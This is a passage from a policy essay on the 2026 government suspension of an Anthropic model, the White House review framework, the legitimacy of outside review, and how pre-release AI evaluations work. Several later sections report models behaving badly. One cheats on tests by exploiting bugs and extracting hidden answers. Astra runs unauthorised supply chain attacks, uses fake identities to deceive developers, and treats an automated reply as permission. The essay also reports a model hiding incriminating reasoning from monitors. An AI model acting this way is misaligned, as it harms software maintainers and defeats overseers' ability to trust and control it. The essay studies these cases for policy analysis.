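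Tom's Hardware noted that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, testers in the department that suspended Fable thought the model's launch safeguards were strong.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been discussing its next model with the administration since before the Fable suspension. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as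 the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI agreed, but objected to the process in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June. It argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. The company agreed because it thought a short preview was the best route to wider release and wanted to help design a repeatable process for later models. Altman had already told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

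GPT-5.6 had not reached the highest level of cyber risk under OpenAI's own standards. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working one on its own. OpenAI still cited the model's increased capability as a reason for a phased release, so it treated the government's request as having some basis.

It is unclear how much say the government had over who got the model. Axios's source described the partners as government-approved, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. The request had no stated legal force, but the same administration had shut down a competitor's model two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

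General release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The preview had lasted 13 days.

### Why testing did not protect Fable 5

Anthropic says that in the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the UK's AISI and several private organisations joined its own teams in trying to break the model's safeguards. By its account, they spent thousands of hours in total and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

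That result did not help Anthropic because the government acted on a lesser flaw. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks would exist, but it had not agreed with officials on how serious one would have to be to justify a recall. It later acknowledged that governments have no shared standard for when to act, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

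- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it

As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It could score higher on effort because, according to Fortune, Anthropic told officials the jailbreak was relatively simple. Anthropic and the government could therefore have used the same scale and still disagreed about the total.

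The testers also had no authority to approve anything. Anthropic had their findings when it launched, but nobody in government had formally accepted them as sufficient, so Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were free to start the assessment again when Amazon's report arrived.

More testing would probably not have removed this problem. Once a model is on general release, far more people probe it than any review team could include, and some of them will find something new. A reviewer's approval is therefore always provisional, and a lab needs to know in advance what will happen when somebody finds a flaw. Fable's suspension is strong evidence that voluntary testing alone will not keep a government from stepping in. It is weaker evidence against a review that ends in an official decision and has agreed rules for reopening that decision.

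### Eighteen days against thirty

The suspension lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, so in days alone it cost less than a full 30-day review. Suppose Anthropic had handed over Fable on 2 June, when Trump signed the order, and the government had taken the whole period. Anthropic could then have given the model to its first partners on 2 July, a day after Fable actually returned to everyone. (Anthropic did not have this option, because the framework did not exist until August.)

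However, a day of suspension is worse than a day of delay, because it interrupts customers' work and makes people wonder whether it will happen again. Customers still waiting for a model have not yet built anything on it. In a letter of 3 August, five senators warned that customers and allies might avoid American models if officials could cut off access without notice (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They also pointed out that a Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension, though it may have risen for other reasons too. Fable had been out for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it.

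If a 30-day delay for review were certain to prevent an 18-day suspension, a lab would benefit only if each suspended day did more than 1.7 times the damage of a delayed day. If the delay only halved the chance of an otherwise certain suspension, the ratio would have to exceed 3.3, and it would have to be higher still if the suspension was unlikely in the first place. This calculation leaves out a better reason for review, which is that it might prevent harm to the public.

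The delay could also be shorter than 30 days, since that is the maximum and a lab can continue its own tests during the review. The GPT-5.6 preview took less than half as long, though OpenAI had been talking to officials for weeks beforehand. But some details of the eventual framework make it harder to run the lab's tests and the government's review at the same time. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, and the framework limits employees' access to a model during the government's review, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). A lab whose researchers use unreleased models every day might mind the limit on access more than the lost sales.

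### Backlash, improvisation or politics

The public had little to do with the suspension. Officials acted on a private report from one of Anthropic's investors, within three days of launch and before any campaign against Fable could form. Trump's allies had asked for vetting in May, but Trump turned down a draft order days later. Critics of fast releases predict a backlash, and the case supports at most the part of that prediction that concerns governments, since the government reversed a release at considerable cost to the company.

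The senators accepted that the government might have been responding to real dangers, but called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked which officials decide, under what legal authority, how a company can appeal, and how the government tells an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. The timing supports their criticism. On 12 June the agencies still had seven weeks to write the tests and framework that the order required, so there was no agreed procedure for a model like Fable. Officials used an export rule written for other purposes and then negotiated the end of the suspension in private.

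Other people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the export controls. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk because it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still open in May. CAISI had also lost its director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials had been uneasy about his past at Anthropic. Sacks denied that these disputes played any part in the export controls, according to Tom's Hardware.

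In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reproduced the same results, yet it stayed on sale, which gives some support to the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic. The suspicion is weakened by the fact that OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, also had to hold back GPT-5.6, although it received a request in advance and Anthropic received an order. If the government had wanted to punish Anthropic, it could also have kept the controls in place for much longer. Bad relations may still have played a smaller part by making officials less willing to give Amodei the extra time he asked for, but nobody has produced direct evidence of this.

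Improvisation explains most of the record, including the missing details, the odd legal instrument and the negotiated ending. It may also explain why OpenAI fared better. OpenAI involved senior officials before its launch, whereas Anthropic had government testers but apparently no understanding with the people who could stop a release. Two cases cannot prove that this made the difference, especially since OpenAI had seen Anthropic's suspension before it answered the government's request.

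### The framework since July

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented it to invited companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

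The known details of the framework come from people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It exempts open-weight models, though officials said they were considering including them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. The framework therefore doesn't cover the models that a lab cannot recall, and the exemption adds to the senators' worry that American companies will face restrictions their Chinese competitors avoid.

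Fortune reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organisations from left and right in asking Trump to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. According to Semafor, companies that do not know the rules may not volunteer for review. Semafor also quoted the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

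In early September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for review under the framework and found the experience "productive". CBS News pointed out that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results or say who took part. Outsiders therefore cannot count the reviews or learn whether one has changed a release, which makes the framework a poor way to reassure the public, even if it improves security.

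The framework also lacked a process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before release, despite the attack on Hugging Face in July. In October three federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, including notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISSI, formerly CAISI, has been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or suppress its findings, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Others hope the move will bring it more money and influence.

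Some members of Congress want to replace the voluntary arrangement. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying it. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

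Anthropic asked for something similar on the day of the suspension, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. The bill would supply the legal basis and the deadlines, but its reviews come before a model's first release and after substantial modifications. Fable 5 was suspended after somebody found a new flaw in it, when it was already on sale and had not changed. As MeriTalk describes the bill, it has no procedure for that situation.

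## What legitimacy is and how outside review could supply it

Anthropic had weeks of outside test results for Fable 5, but officials did not accept that the company could decide for itself to keep the model on sale. The company lacked legitimacy, which is acceptance that someone is entitled to make a decision, even by people who dislike the outcome. A football fan can think the referee got a penalty wrong and still accept that the referee was entitled to decide. Supporters of external review hope it could win similar acceptance for labs' decisions, so that a release could go ahead without a fight even if many people would have preferred to wait.

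### Popularity, trust and legality are different things

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) gave the definition of legitimacy that most later research on companies uses. An organisation is legitimate if people generally perceive its actions as "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of their society. Suchman distinguished three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when people accept a company because it is useful to them. Moral legitimacy rests on approval of what the company does. A company has cognitive legitimacy when it is so familiar that hardly anyone thinks to question it.

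*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review Suchman co-wrote, later dropped "desirable" from his definition because the word invites confusion with reputation, which depends on how much people like an organisation. Popularity is therefore a poor guide to legitimacy. Voters like Google better than Anthropic, but that doesn't mean they accept Google alone deciding when a model is safe.

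Trust is an expectation that someone will behave well. Trustworthiness is whether they deserve that trust, and the public can misjudge it. Stephens (2025), in *Legitimacy in the Literature*, similarly distinguishes appearing to meet people's norms from actually meeting them. People can also grant legitimacy without trust, as voters do when they obey a law signed by a president they think is dishonest. Legitimacy also differs from legality. American labs break no law by releasing a model without a permit, but many people still object.

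Deephouse and colleagues describe four states an organisation can be in. People may take it for granted ("accepted"), examine it and approve ("proper"), argue about it ("debated"), or think it should be radically reformed or closed ("illegitimate"). Most shoppers take an old food company for granted, while government inspectors keep checking it. Frontier labs are in the debated state. Deephouse and colleagues say organisations often become accepted when an influential body, such as a state agency, has recently examined and approved them. External review would have to work the same way, with a respected examiner giving other people a reason to stop questioning the labs. But the researchers add that regulators may examine well-known organisations only as a formality, in which case the public learns very little from their approval.

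### Results, procedure and a say

Political scientists have studied the closely related problem of why people obey decisions they did not want. Scharpf (2009), in *Legitimacy in the Multilevel European Polity*, argues that shared beliefs about legitimacy create a sense of obligation, so the losing side consents and the government needs fewer controls and punishments. The need for legitimacy grows with the sacrifice a decision demands and shrinks if people can opt out. A hospital can decline to buy an AI model but cannot opt out of attacks by people who use one. By Scharpf's reasoning, a lab that releases a model with strong hacking skills needs a lot of legitimacy.

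Scharpf distinguished two ways a government can earn legitimacy, by producing good results and by giving citizens a say. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, adds a third, the quality of the procedure, which includes competence, accountability, transparency and openness to the people affected. She thinks good results can make up for citizens having little say, and vice versa, but that even an excellent procedure cannot make up for a lack of either. A bad procedure still does damage. In 1999, for example, the European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting, and the scandal overshadowed its achievements.

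These theories are about governments, and a lab has no citizens or police. But they still apply to the part of a lab's work that imposes risk on outsiders.

A technical review helps most with results. If reviewers find a flaw and the lab fixes it, fewer people get hurt. A review can also improve the procedure, because someone other than the lab has examined the model and can explain how they did it. But it gives the public almost no say. Reviewers who measure how much a model helps with building a weapon don't ask anyone how much risk is acceptable, or ask office workers whether they want their jobs reorganised. An elected body could answer those questions by setting the standard that reviewers apply.

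Deephouse and colleagues report a distinction between performance challenges, in which critics say that an organisation is failing at its job, and value challenges, in which they object to the job itself. Test results can address the worry that a model's safeguards are weak, but they do little to address the objection of those who support Sanders's bill because they think nobody should build superintelligent AI at all.

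People can approve of a company's decision and still object to how it was made. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model over safety concerns, and the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from academics. Fazl Barez of Oxford University called the decision "great news" but said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield University also welcomed it, but wanted governments rather than AI companies to lead regulation.

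### Two reasons to invite reviewers

A lab may seek outside review to find hazards its own staff have missed or to get other people to accept its decisions. Anthropic gave both reasons when it hired Accenture in September. The evaluators would "identify blind spots" and give the public a "more informed account" of the benefits and risks of new models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

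A thorough secret review can achieve the first aim and mostly miss the second. Suppose government specialists test a model in a classified setting, find that it can design a new kind of attack, and get the lab to fix the problem. The release is then safer, but the public has no more reason than before to accept it. The White House framework has this weakness. Such a review can still win acceptance from the officials who read it, and those officials took Fable 5 off the market.

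A shallow public review has the opposite fault. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave early access to the team that later became METR. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (Barnes, 2024) explains why that work should not be treated as an audit. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version OpenAI released. They worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what they found. There was no formal expectation that their findings would influence the release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 named the team and stated the limits on its access, but some people still thought METR had audited the model.

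Finding hazards and winning public acceptance can also require different choices from a lab. To find hazards, it should pick the reviewer most likely to embarrass it and hand over the model early. If it mainly wants acceptance, it may be tempted to choose easy tests and publicise the result. Even a sincere lab cannot publish everything, because details of a weakness may help an attacker. Anthropic has said publicly that it wants to narrow the gap between what it and its examiners know about its models, and has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Under that arrangement, the public relies on the examiner's judgement without seeing all the evidence.

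### What a clean report is worth

A clean report should make an outsider less worried if the reviewer would probably have flagged a bad model. In an example with invented numbers, an outsider thinks before any review that there is a 10% chance that a model is unacceptably risky. The reviewer flags 70% of risky models and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are risky and 900 are safe. The reviewer flags 70 of the risky ones and 90 of the safe ones. That leaves 840 clean reports, of which 30 are for risky models:

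P(risky | clean) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.03 / 0.84 ≈ 3.6%

Now suppose labs suppress half of all flags, chosen at random, and the public sees clean reports instead. This adds 35 risky models and 45 safe ones to the clean group, raising the chance that a model in that group is risky to 7.1%.

| What the outsider knows | Risky models | Safe models | Chance that the model is risky |
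|---|---|---|---|
| No review has taken place | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Clean report, every flag published | 30 | 810 | 30 / 840 = 3.6% |
| Clean report, half of flags suppressed | 65 | 855 | 65 / 920 = 7.1% |

Suppression has removed more than half of the reassurance. This also hurts honest labs, because outsiders who cannot tell which labs suppress findings have to discount every clean report. A lab that gives up the power to suppress findings, and can prove it, makes its good results more believable.

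Assuming that labs suppress flags at random is generous, because a lab has most reason to hide the correct ones. If labs suppressed 80 of the 160 flags, including all 70 for risky models, the clean group would contain 100 risky models and 820 safe ones. A model with a clean report would then have a 10.9% chance of being risky, slightly higher than if there had been no review. A lab that dislikes a report might also publish nothing, so outsiders should be wary of a release that lacks the usual report.

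The example also assumes that the outsider knows how often the reviewer is right, but nobody has a long record of frontier reviews from which to estimate this. According to the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said at an October 2024 workshop that there was no clear framework for knowing which outside evaluators to trust, and on which subjects.

Treating risk as a yes-or-no matter ignores how bad the harm could be. People might tolerate a 3.6% chance that a model leaks some customer data, but few would accept a 3.6% chance of a pandemic. The arithmetic also doesn't cover who decides what counts as "unacceptably risky" or what happens after a model is flagged. In the example, 90 of the 160 flagged models are safe, so a lab would often be right to dispute a warning, and the public would need some way to tell justified disputes from excuses.

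### Does review change what people accept?

Most Americans say they want outside review. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, a week after the Fable suspension. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported independent review of the most powerful models before deployment, the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. Support for independent review was similar among Democrats (91%) and Republicans (87%).

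People readily support a safety measure when a pollster mentions no drawbacks, so surveys that make them choose between options are more informative. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, put a series of choices to 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative, and its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) reports that they preferred required review to voluntary review by nearly three to one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns on AI policy, found a similar pattern among Republican voters. According to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), 71% wanted mandatory testing, 17% preferred to leave it to companies and 12% wanted no testing before release.

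Both groups have an interest in these results, but the margins are large. The results also suggest a problem for labs that hope to gain acceptance by voluntarily inviting reviewers in, because most voters want a test that the company cannot skip.

People are much less sure who should do the judging. When Verasight asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. The poll did not offer independent reviewers as an answer, so it does not show how many people would have chosen METR or a university. The best choice of reviewer may also vary by country, since a government's approval would probably reassure people more in Southeast Asia than in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Southeast Asians as consistently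 the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, and North Americans and Europeans as more sceptical.

These figures don't show that review changes minds, since someone can demand an independent test and still oppose the release after the model passes. Older research on endorsement and certification, some of which Deephouse and colleagues summarise, comes closer to showing such an effect. A 1994 study by Hayagreeva Rao found that winning public endurance contests built legitimacy for early car manufacturers and for their industry as a whole. Other researchers found that non-profits in Toronto survived longer if they had endorsements and ties to other organisations.

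These findings are encouraging, but they apply only partly to AI reviews. Well-run charities attract endorsements and would probably have outlasted other charities anyway, so the endorsements may explain little of their survival. Any spectator at the car contests could see whether a car finished, but few people can judge a report on a model's ability to do biology. Finishing a long race also showed only that a car was reliable, and did not settle whether pedestrians wanted cars on their streets.

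### The nuclear industry's peer reviewers

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a more detailed precedent. The American nuclear industry founded it after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Accounts differ on how voluntary its founding was. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* dates it to two weeks after the accident, while Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes it to the recommendation of a panel President Carter had set up.

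INPO sends experienced plant operators to inspect other companies' plants. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe the inspections as intrusive and comprehensive. The industry helps write the standards and supplies staff for the inspection teams, but INPO makes the decisions. Once a year, INPO brings the companies' chief executives together in a closed session and shows them all a ranking of the plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

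They have good reason to care. A document on the website of the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, attributes the arrangement to the industry's recognition that any one company's actions affect all the others. Rees (1994) named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this predicament and judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The companies also share financial risk, and membership is voluntary mainly in name. Under federal law each plant in effect helps to insure the rest, and a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, according to Devanney in *Why is INPO far more effective*.

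Frontier labs suffer from each other's failures too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, non-profits sued OpenAI and four of its competitors. But a lab has no insurer that could make review a condition of doing business. Labs also compete much more directly than electricity companies in different regions did in 1979, and an inspector from a rival could learn secrets worth billions of dollars.

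INPO's record mostly supports using peer review to find hazards. It is a poor example of earning public acceptance, because its strongest pressure on members comes from a ranking that the public never sees. The United States approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012, though high costs were a major reason. INPO also worked alongside a federal regulator with power over the plants. In 2010, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling. The commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, said the body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. American AI labs have no equivalent regulator, so a body modeled on INPO would have to do more on its own than INPO did.

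### The safety-washing objection

Some critics fear that external review will lead to safety-washing, where a lab lets a respected organisation run a few tests, mentions them in the system card and gains trust that the work does not justify. This may leave the public worse off than no review would, because people who believe that someone is checking the labs will press less hard for a law. It can happen without anyone lying, as the GPT-4 case shows.

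METR itself had this worry. In her 2024 post, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its priority was to develop the science of evaluation. She wanted third-party evaluators to have formal arrangements and guaranteed access, and said that METR had neither. Outsiders who were reassured by METR's involvement with GPT-4 or Claude were relying on METR to warn them of problems, which it was not free to do.

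Research on other industries suggests that a lab also takes a risk if it sets up outside review but keeps it separate from how it actually works. Companies sometimes do this with compliance programmes, and scholars call it decoupling. Deephouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that it can lead to misconduct and then to challenges from the people the programme was supposed to reassure. If a lab has advertised its reviewers and then has an accident, it looks dishonest as well as careless.

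Defenders of review can point out that a good reviewer states the limits of its work. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on evidence the public could not see, and it reported that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports. METR's terms have improved since 2024. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under an arrangement announced in October 2026, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents but can require narrowly defined redactions.

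If every careful reviewer boycotted the labs until the terms were perfect, the labs could still hire less careful ones. Under such a boycott, outsiders would also have learned much less about the attack on Hugging Face. It seems better for reviewers to take part, publish the terms and leave if a lab misrepresents them.

These replies work best for people who read the reports. Most of the public will see only a headline saying that independent experts are inside the company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He added that the comparison with bank examiners counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of them. He still preferred the arrangement to none, but thought people should treat it as a pilot. A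 lab that agreed could call it a pilot whenever it cites its reviewers, and name the systems they did not have time to examine.

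## What reviewers can establish before a release

The weight a reviewer's verdict deserves depends on what the reviewer examined. Some outside reviewers measure what a model can do, some try to get past its safeguards, and some check the lab's own argument that the risk is acceptable. People often call all of this "testing", though reviewers learn different things from each.

| Kind of review | Question | What reviewers need | What a good result means |
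|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What can the model do if nothing holds it back? | A version without safeguards, and plenty of computing power | The model failed at these tasks under these conditions |
| Safeguards test | How hard is it to get past the protections? | The model as customers will use it | These attackers did not get through in the time they had |
| Review of the risk argument | Does the evidence support the lab's conclusion? | Internal evidence, and staff who will answer questions | The reasoning holds up on the evidence the reviewers saw |

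### Agreeing on a claim

The reviewers and the lab first have to decide which claim to test. They can test whether a model is able to take over a particular simulated network without human help, but they can't test the claim "this model is safe", because it covers every possible use. Testing a narrower claim gives a firmer answer but covers fewer uses.

Before OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol on general release, METR (2026) evaluated it and concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research. The evaluation focused more on capabilities than on alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended. METR thought that current models stay under human control more because they lack the ability to escape it than because they behave well. Citing the result as evidence about biological weapons goes beyond the claim METR examined.

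### Access

The lab then decides what to share with reviewers. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a second version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model generates while it works through a problem.

The version tested matters because labs often keep changing a model until shortly before release. The team that tested GPT-4 in 2023 never had the version released to customers. The UK's AISI also had a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

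A model's chain of thought helps testers tell whether it failed a task because it could not do it or because it was not trying. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI analysis of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This kind of evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it.

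Outside testers cannot observe some facts, such as how the lab trained the model. For the GPT-5 evaluation, OpenAI answered a checklist of assurances, and METR said the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But that confidence depends on OpenAI having answered honestly. Embedded evaluators may be able to check some of these answers themselves.

### Time

Testing periods have become much shorter since GPT-4. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of a newer OpenAI model were getting less than a week.

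Review periods before a release are still short. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. For Astra, SecureBio agreed to five business days and reduced the scope of its assessment, but then received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Other testers may have had longer. OpenAI promised in early August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities, and it began the rollout on 3 September, so any testing that started after the promise had less than four weeks.

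A short review window weakens a reassuring result more than a worrying one. If SecureBio finds a dangerous ability in four days, the model has that ability, but if it finds nothing, the model may lack the ability or SecureBio may have needed more time.

Reviewers can make up for some of the lost time by preparing tests in advance. Running a test is often quick, but Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building its simulated network, Zero Energy. A reviewer with a test ready can learn a lot in a week, unless the new model does something the test wasn't built to catch.

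### Running the tests

Models sometimes cheat, which makes their scores hard to interpret. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the instructions prohibited. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

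METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It based its conclusion about the model largely on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

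AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, but testers who count every cheat as a failure may underrate the model, since finding a hidden answer also takes skill.

### From report to decision

After testing, the reviewers write up their findings, the lab responds and somebody decides whether to release the model. The public may not see the findings until after that decision. AISI tested Astra before release but published its post on the results on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began.

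In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked software outside the scope of a security test. It created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and planted malicious code in open-source projects. It completed a supply chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

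Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

OpenAI's system card described outside evaluations with simulated supply chain attacks and fake identities, but the launch announcement left them out, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI had a reasonable case for going ahead with the release, since AISI had tested Astra without the classifiers meant to block such attacks.

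In OpenAI's own tests, Astra looked better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, the reverse of the result in AISI's simulation. OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted honeypots, tempting targets that a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypots in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. Part of the gap in AISI's simulation may reflect Astra's greater skill, because a weaker model can attempt an attack and fail to complete it. Even so, a lab that had run only one of these tests could have honestly published a very misleading comparison.

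OpenAI revised the card on 9 September, after Astra had launched, to clarify that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

The lab can respond to a bad finding by retraining the model, adding a filter, restricting access or disputing the result. A reviewer cannot tell whether a fix worked without testing the new version. The lab then decides whether to release the model, often without having said in advance which results would stop the release.

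### A capability test: Claude Mythos Preview

In AISI's evaluation in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that AISI had built. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

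Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can do it but give only a rough idea of how often it will succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Performance was still improving at the cap, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might do better.

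The lack of active defenders made the test network easier to attack than a real one, as did the lack of any penalty for actions that would trigger a security alert. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. It said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves the kind of systems that control industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts, so AISI could conclude little from the failure about the model's ability to attack industrial systems, such as those in factories and power stations.

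A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If both versions were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as 3 versus 6 completions would turn up by chance in more than a third of such comparisons. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement, because no model had done so before.

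AISI built Zero Energy to be harder, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI published these results on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release and almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's rollout began.

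If a model passes a test every time, reviewers cannot tell from that test how much more the model can do. AISI had also misconfigured a router in Zero Energy, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

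### A safeguards test: hidden instructions and GPT-6 Astra

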